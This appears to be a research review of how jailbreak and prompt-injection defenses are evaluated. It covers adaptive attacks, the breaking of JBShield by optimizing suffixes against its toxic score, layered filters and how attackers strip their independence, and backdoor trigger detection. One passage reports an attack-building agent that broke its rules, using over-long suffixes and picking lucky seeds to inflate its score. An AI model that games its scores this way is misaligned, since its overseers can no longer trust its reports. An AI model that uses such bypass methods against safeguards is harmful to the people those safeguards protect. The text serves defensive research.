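*Adaptive Adversaries* (Devina Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), presented at ICML 2026, measured the effect of repeated attempts more systematically, using a benchmark of 21 scenarios. In each scenario, a model carries out a task, such as scoring vendors, while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The attacker wins if the model gives a forbidden output, such as a secret password. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds.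 The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender started afresh each round.

| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The ASR was still rising when the contests ended at round 15, so even the right-hand column understates what a patient attacker could do.

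The increase alone doesn't show that the attackers learned anything, because 15 independent attempts at 1% would give an ASR of 14%. In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, with 15 attempts per contest, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers without that history won none. This suggests that attackers do learn from feedback, so a lack of feedback is another sign of a weak test, even if the attacker gets many attempts.

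Feedback can include more than the model's reply. When Nasr and colleagues attacked the filters, they gave the search program each filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. With the score, the program can distinguish attempts that nearly passed the filter from those that were far from passing, but users of a real service would rarely see the score.

Jain, Hartmann and Li also tested a defender that kept the conversation history. On three scenarios, the ASR was 57.4% against a defender without that history and 31.5% against one with it. When they gave the attacker instructions tailored to a defender with memory, the ASR fell to 14.8%. Because the untailored attack succeeded more often, the fair figure for this defender is at least 31.5%. A test that used only the tailored attack could have been called adaptive, but it would have reported less than half that figure.

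They also replayed 62 successful attack sequences, which worked 67% of the time against the model each had originally beaten and 12% of the time against the other models. A list of prompts that broke someone else's system is therefore a poor test of a new one. Three attacker models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but the three had three times as many contests, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the variety of attackers.

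### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

*JBShield* (2025) proposes a detector that reads the model's activations while the model processes a prompt. The detector computes a toxic score, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and a jailbreak score, which separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. A second component alters the activations to push the model toward a safe answer.

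In their adaptive tests, the designers modified three types of attack, including GCG, to lower the toxic score and raise the jailbreak score, and generated 50 prompts per model. They concluded that the defense "maintains exceptional robustness". They reported a 0% attack success rate for the adapted GCG attack on Llama 3 8B.

Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, couldn't rerun that attack because the paper that reported it doesn't describe the objective in detail and they found no public code. They confirmed that standard GCG fails, then tried several objectives of their own on 100 harmful requests. They report each ASR as a share of the suffixes that the search finished. The table converts their results to successes per 100 requests, so requests without a finished suffix count as failures.

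| What the suffix was optimized to suppress | Finished suffixes with a toxic score over the threshold | Successes per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 92.8% | 6 |
| Jailbreak score | 100% | 0 |
| Toxic score | 0% | 47 |
| Refusal and toxic score | 0% | 47 |

Had they stopped after the first objective, they would have reported a new, tailored attack that JBShield almost always survived.

Derya and Sunar present the last attack as their strongest, with an ASR of 53.4% compared with 50.0% for the one that targets only the toxic score. But the last attack finished suffixes for 88 requests and the other for 94, so each succeeded on 47 of the 100 requests. Lowering the toxic score therefore accounts for the success of both attacks. This makes the original 0% harder to explain, since the designers had also targeted the toxic score. Their search may have been too short, or its goals may have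 conflicted, but nobody can tell without knowing the objective they used.

The last attack also worked 30.7% of the time against the full system, with the second component switched on. After the detector was recalibrated with different numbers of examples, the attack still succeeded against it between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time.

Derya and Sunar then built a replacement called RTV. It measures how closely a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at three layers and five token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. RTV flags a prompt if these numbers are far from those of both ordinary harmless prompts and ordinary harmful ones. At a false positive rate of about 5%, it caught all 164 suffixes from the attack that had broken JBShield.

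The paper rightly also attacks RTV with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. The paper attributes this to a conflict between the attacker's goals, because a prompt that suppresses refusal can't easily produce activations like those of a harmless one.

There is a simpler possible explanation. The attacks minimize a loss that includes the term

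$$\frac{\lambda}{d_+^2+\epsilon},$$

where *d*₊ is the prompt's distance from harmless prompts, λ is a weight and ε is a tiny constant. Derya and Sunar say that this term pushes the prompt toward the harmless group. But the term gets smaller as the distance grows, so minimizing it pushes the prompt away, which makes RTV more likely to flag it. This may be only a misprint. However, the smallest of the five weights they tried worked best in their pilot, as one would expect if the term was hurting the attack. Until someone checks the code or repeats the test with a term that rewards a shorter distance, the 7% is weak evidence for RTV.

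The test has other limits. Most runs used nearly all of the 600 allowed steps, and the only model tested was Llama 3 8B. RTV also caught only 58% of ordinary PAIR prompts and 72% of AutoDAN prompts, compared with 77% and 97% for JBShield. An attacker facing RTV would probably start with PAIR instead of a modified GCG.

### How often papers run adaptive tests

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (2025) examines 183 papers on backdoor defenses from leading conferences, most of them about images. About 58% of the defenses consider an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that researchers "almost never" test defenses against attackers who know about them.

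The count doesn't distinguish a serious attempt from a single weak one, and most of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already passed adaptive tests.

No comparable count seems to exist for jailbreak defenses. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) comes closest. It reports that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys judged attacks by ASR alone, but this doesn't show whether anyone adapted the attacks. Nasr and colleagues' view that most jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses don't face strong adaptive attacks is informed, but it isn't a count. It would therefore be premature to say that backdoor researchers test more rigorously.

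### Objections to the strict standard

Some people object that real attackers know less than these tests assume, since few of them have access to a filter's weights or have read its designers' paper. Nasr and colleagues answer with Kerckhoffs's rule, the principle that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key.

Their results also suggest that keeping a defense secret from attackers gives limited protection. MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions in both runs. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about the defense, and 95% of the time with full information. The human competitors didn't know which defenses they faced, if any, and still beat every one.

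The objection is stronger for attacks that need gradients from a private model. In that case, an evaluator can report one ASR for an attacker with full knowledge and another for the attacker the operator expects. Leaving out the full-knowledge ASR would be a mistake, because attackers tend to learn more after deployment while the defense stays the same.

A harder objection is that nobody knows what the strongest attack is. In image research, simple gradient methods reliably found near-worst cases, so a designer knew roughly when a test was good enough. Text has no such benchmark, because neither the attacks nor the harm can be exactly defined. Rando and colleagues also note that people working by hand still often beat the automated methods. However many attacks a designer has tried, a critic can always ask for another.

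Nasr and colleagues treat surviving their attacks as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they warn against designing defenses just to beat those attacks. A designer can still show that the search for attacks was serious. The same attack should break both the undefended model and a deliberately weakened version of the defense, and the ASR should have stopped rising well before the budget ran out. If a test meets these conditions with several different kinds of attack, its low ASR is some evidence of robustness, although someone may still find a better attack later.

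Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want scientific understanding should study narrower problems with exact definitions, like earlier image research that limited how much an attack could change the pixels. They accept vaguer goals in research on real-world security when the harm is clear, but they want researchers to say which kind of work they are doing.

The most practical objection to strong adaptive tests is that most research groups cannot run a competition with 500 people, and the designers of a defense may lack the expertise to build a tailored attack. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers at least spend some time attacking their own defense by hand, since they know its weak points best, and release it in a form that others can easily query.

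AI agents are now making tailored tests less work to develop. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attacks and a program that scored new ones using a fixed amount of compute. The agents designed and tested about 100 variants per run, largely unattended. Against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, the best variant had an ASR of 80%, compared with 48% for the best existing attack. In *AutoRISE* (2026), an agent similarly rewrites an attack program, runs it for a fixed time and keeps the change if the score improves.

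*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least survive such an agent. This is reasonable for defenses whose weights are available, because the agents mostly combined and tuned published methods, which is tedious work that designers tend to skip. This test wouldn't replace the others, because the agents' attacks all need gradients.

Someone also has to watch the agent. In one run, after exhausting its legitimate ideas, the agent began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed and picking lucky random seeds, which improved its score but not its results on new requests. Agents also can't break every defense yet. *Claudini* reports that the best agents on *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark of published image defenses, broke 21% of the real defenses and 75% of those written as exercises. Newer models will probably do better.

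The argument that adaptive attacks are unrealistic also gets weaker as attacks require less skilled labor. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) observes that defenders have long assumed attackers can't tailor an attack to every target, because skilled labor is scarce. AI agents remove much of that scarcity. The paper is about cyberattacks in general, but the point applies equally to a small company's prompt filter, which few people would once have bothered to study.

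## Measure what a breakable defense still adds

A filter that a determined attacker can beat may still be worth keeping. Most people who send jailbreaks may not be that determined, and the filter may stop enough of them to justify the inconvenience to ordinary users. An operator can't decide this from an adaptive test alone, because the test measures the filter only against the attackers who try hardest.

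### What to count

Suppose a share π_*i* of all prompts comes from attackers of type *i*. The defense lowers their success rate by Δ_*i*, and each success does harm *h_i*. The defense also wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless prompts, at a cost *c* each, and costs *k* per prompt in computing, delay and worse answers. Its average value per prompt is

$$V=\sum_i \pi_i\,\Delta_i\,h_i-\Big(1-\sum_i \pi_i\Big) f c-k.$$

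Nobody can fill in every term. The harm is especially hard to estimate, and Anthropic notes that there is no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is. But an evaluator can measure most of the rest:

- how far the ASR falls for attackers who don't adapt
- how far it falls for attackers who do, and how many extra attempts or hours they need to get back to the undefended rate
- the false positive rate on the service's own traffic
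- the added delay and computing per prompt
- the loss of quality in ordinary answers

Each type of attacker needs a separate row in the results. Suppose 990 attacks come from people trying a prompt they found online and 10 come from determined attackers. A filter that stops 90% of the first group's attacks and 10% of the second's stops 892 of the 1,000 attacks. But if a successful attack from the second group does 1,000 times as much harm as one from the first, the filter prevents only 17% of the harm.

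A defense can also make a successful attack less useful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two jailbreaks that got past Anthropic's earlier classifiers by scattering the request through other text and disguising the answer. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under the other. An ASR that counts any harmful answer as a success doesn't measure this loss of accuracy.

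### What real attackers do

Surveys suggest that much jailbreaking is casual. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 regular chatbot users in Britain in 2024. About 28% said they had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, and roughly half of those had done so more than once. Entertainment, testing the limits and wanting specific information were about equally common motives. Most of these attempts probably do little harm, so stopping them adds little to *V*.

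In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analyzed over two million conversations and found that jailbreaks were hardly more complex than ordinary chat. They conclude that users do not get past a certain level of sophistication. However, they count a conversation as a successful jailbreak if an automatic scorer rates both sides as toxic, so they would include a user who trades insults with a chatbot and might miss one who politely extracts dangerous instructions.

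Determined attackers also exist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that sophisticated actors continuously test the company's safeguards. However, Anthropic chose the report's cases because they were notable and calls them untypical, so they can't show how common such attackers are. The security company ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found people offering jailbreaks for recent Claude models on Telegram, but these offers don't show that the jailbreaks worked.

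A determined attacker may not need long to get past safeguards. In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO's prompts set off safeguards on all four, but GAO then got past them with common bypass techniques. Each platform produced a workable attack plan in under 12 hours.

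None of these sources measures how many real attackers change their prompts in response to an input defense, which is the number an operator most needs.

### How long a break stays useful

The distinction between casual and determined attackers no longer holds once someone shares a working jailbreak, because casual attackers can copy what a determined one adapted. *Do Anything Now* (2023) traced jailbreaks that mostly appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Public sharing also gives defenders a chance to find the attack, and some Discord users asked others not to post prompts publicly for that reason.

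In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date. They trained one on the first month of a ten-month collection from 2023, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that pace, an operator could retrain about three times in the 23 days a prompt took to reach websites.

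These figures favor simple detectors, since even the one that was never updated caught over 94% of the shared jailbreaks. But Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, and they partly simulated usage by sampling jailbreaks according to the votes each received on a website. Also, when the detector is retrained on its own labels, any jailbreak it missed goes into the next training set marked as harmless.

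### When layers multiply

The usual argument for running several weak defenses is that an attack has to get past all of them. If filter A misses 10% of attacks and filter B misses 10%, the share that both miss is

$$P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses}\mid A\text{ misses}).$$

Suppose filters A and B each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. If B misses half of the attacks that A misses, 5% get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get past both, and B stops no additional attacks and only adds false positives.

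Even if the filters' errors are independent at first, an attacker who optimizes against both filters removes that independence. Suppose the attacker writes 1,000 candidate prompts and the filters together miss 1% of them. The attacker keeps only the ten that get through, so both filters miss every prompt used in the attack. The second filter still makes the search longer, since the attacker needs about 100 candidates to find one that passes instead of 10. An operator keeps more of that benefit by giving the same reply whichever filter blocks a prompt. Otherwise the attacker may be able to get past the filters one at a time, which could take closer to 20 attempts than 100.

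### CASCADE: fixed attacks on combined defenses

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published in September 2026, studied how to combine defenses at three stages: input guards, input modification, and output guards, which screen the answer. It began with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, and kept five attacks that worked well on undefended models. Before attacking the defenses, it dropped those that most damaged ordinary answers, including SmoothLLM and the windowed perplexity filter. The table lists its three recommended combinations. The ASR reductions are averages over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

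| Priority | Combination | ASR reduction | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Two input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

On two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the combinations cut the attack success rate by 85% to 100%. The two larger combinations also rejected 7% to 8% of XSTest's safe prompts, which resemble harmful requests, while the smallest rejected only 1.2%. But the smallest lowered answer quality the most, by 6.3% and 10.1%, compared with at most 2.5% for the others. An operator who checked only one of these measures could pick the wrong combination.

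The study also shows why an evaluator should measure what a layer adds to those already running. The perplexity filter alone cut the ASR by only 19.2%, and it did little against adapted GCG in the earlier tests. Adding it to three other input guards raised the ASR reduction from 94.2% to 95.4% but increased the loss of answer quality from 9.9% to 11.5%.

To check whether the guards fail independently, the next table multiplies the shares of successful attacks that each guard alone failed to stop and compares the product with the share that the combination failed to stop.

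| Combination | Left if independent | Left in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard, on the prompt | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| The same two plus gpt-oss-safeguard | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard, on the answer | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| Four output guards | 2.7% | 12.4% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 1.3% | 5.4% |

Every combination did worse than it would have if the guards' errors were independent, and both combinations of four guards let through more than four times as many successful attacks as expected. The comparison is rough because it multiplies averages over attacks of different difficulty, which alone could produce some of the gap. Spreading the guards across stages didn't clearly make their errors more independent.

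None of the attackers adapted to any part of the stack. Even the attack labeled "Adaptive" reuses a template and suffix that Andriushchenko and colleagues had already published. The attackers got up to 80 queries per goal, so the study gives a good estimate of how the combinations would do against people working through a library of known jailbreaks, but it provides little evidence about other attackers. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered pipeline on which fixed attacks had an ASR of 0%, but an attack designed to defeat each layer succeeded 71% of the time.

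### A layered defense against an attacker who keeps trying

In a November 2026 study, Bayoumi and colleagues tested several defenses stacked together. The stack wraps the user's message in markers, tells the model to treat the marked text as data, and adds a safety reminder. After the model answers, the same model rereads the answer in a fresh context and replaces it with a refusal if it looks harmful. The table compares the ASR for one fixed prompt per request with that for an attacker who has ten attempts. In the table, "spotlighting" means the markers alone, and "self-reminder" means the reminder alone.

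| Defense | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama 3.1 8B, fixed | Llama 3.1 8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Bayoumi and colleagues say that on Qwen, fixed prompts make the defenses look about three times as protective as they are. That seems too harsh, because the undefended model also does much worse when the attacker gets ten attempts. Compared with no defense, the layered defense cuts Qwen's ASR by 71% on fixed prompts and 39% over ten attempts. On Llama, the cuts are 82% and 75%, so fixed prompts overstated the protection only slightly.

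The results also give a rough idea of how much extra work the defense creates for an attacker. On Qwen, ten attempts against the layered defense succeeded more often than one attempt against the undefended model, so an attacker needs fewer than ten times as many attempts to match the undefended success rate. On Llama, ten attempts against the defense still succeeded less often than one attempt without it.

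The attacker worked against the full stack, since it saw only the answers the defense released. But it wasn't told how the defense worked, and it seems to have learned little from the answers. In a sample of 100 requests on Qwen, it beat the layered defense on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it couldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The 45.0% therefore mostly reflects persistence, and an attacker who knew the design might do better.

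Bayoumi and colleagues argue that the two input defenses share a weakness, because both rely on the model obeying an added instruction. On Qwen, the attacker beat the self-reminder on 73% of the requests on which it beat spotlighting. If the defenses failed independently, the overlap would be 60%. Even two identical defenses would overlap by only about 78%, because about a quarter of outcomes changed when the same attack was rerun on the same system. The observed 73% is closer to 78% than to 60%, which supports their argument.

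The output check added more protection. In the fixed test on Qwen, it lowered the ASR from 18.3% with the hardened prompt alone to 9.7%. It also caused only 16 of the defense's 49 wrong refusals of safe XSTest prompts on Qwen, and 4 of 64 on Llama. The output check alone might offer the best trade-off between blocking attacks and refusing safe prompts, but it wasn't tested without the hardened prompt.

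The layered defense raised false refusals on XSTest from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Bayoumi and colleagues calculate that on Qwen, the attack success rate fell 11.7 points for each extra point of false refusals with the self-reminder, but only 2.9 points with the layered defense. The 11.7 figure is based on three extra refusals out of 250 prompts. By the same calculation, the two defenses are almost equal on Llama, at 2.1 points for the self-reminder and 2.0 for the layered defense.

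### Costs on real traffic

XSTest exaggerates false refusals because its safe prompts resemble harmful ones. Cunningham and colleagues instead ran their newest system on a month of Claude's real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those may have been real attacks, so the false positive rate is at most about 0.05%, or 500 prompts in a million. The system uses very little compute to check the model's activations on every exchange, and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that needs more. This design uses 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation.

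Paid testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Testers of the system's previous generation had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. The drop could be due to chance, because at the older rate 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. For an intermediate version, experts outside the paid program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks that the paid testers had missed.

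A stack of defenses can also reach a low ASR while leaving the agent unable to do most of its work. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested combined defenses against prompt injection for tool-using agents. With one stack of four defenses, the ASR on fixed attacks was 0%, but the agent completed only 5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80% when undefended. With a stack of two other defenses, the agent completed 77.5% of tasks and the ASR was 0.4%. Attacks tailored to each full stack succeeded 8% of the time against both, so the larger stack made the agent much less useful without making it harder to attack. An operator who saw only the 0% ASR might have connected the agent to more sensitive accounts and ended up worse off than with no defense.

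### The same accounting for backdoors

The only people with a working trigger are probably the poisoner and the few others the poisoner gives or sells it to. They already know it works, so few of them are casual attackers, and the case for stopping people who don't adapt is weaker than it is for jailbreaks. The surveys and conversation studies above cover jailbreaks and don't measure how often people use planted triggers, so the numbers below are only illustrative.

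Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of which contain a trigger, and a detector catches nine of them. At a 5% false positive rate, it would also raise about 50,000 false alarms. At 0.05%, it would raise 500, and fewer than 2% of all alarms would still be real. If the model has no backdoor, every alarm is false. BEAT's repeated sampling also takes compute, and users have to wait for the result if the operator uses BEAT to block prompts.

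Unlike a jailbreak detector, a trigger detector can reveal with a single confirmed catch that the model itself is poisoned. The operator can then withdraw the model and stop every later use of the trigger. If misses were independent, a detector that catches only 30% of uses would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten uses. They may not be independent, because a backdoor that delays compliance could get past BEAT every time.

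This makes it reasonable to run the detector on stored prompts instead of live ones. False alarms take up an investigator's time but don't block anyone, and users don't have to wait. The operator can also save computing by checking only a sample, although this might miss a rarely used trigger. Someone still has to sort real alarms from false ones. Piet and colleagues describe a follow-up check that could help. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request, attaches it to other harmful requests and looks for harmful answers. They designed it for jailbreaks, but it should also expose a trigger that switches off refusal in general.

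For that kind of backdoor, it may be better to add an ordinary filter for harmful requests before a trigger detector. The attacker still has to ask for something harmful, and a separately trained filter is unlikely to respond to the trigger. The filter would also stop some jailbreaks, so the same burden on clean traffic would provide protection against both threats.
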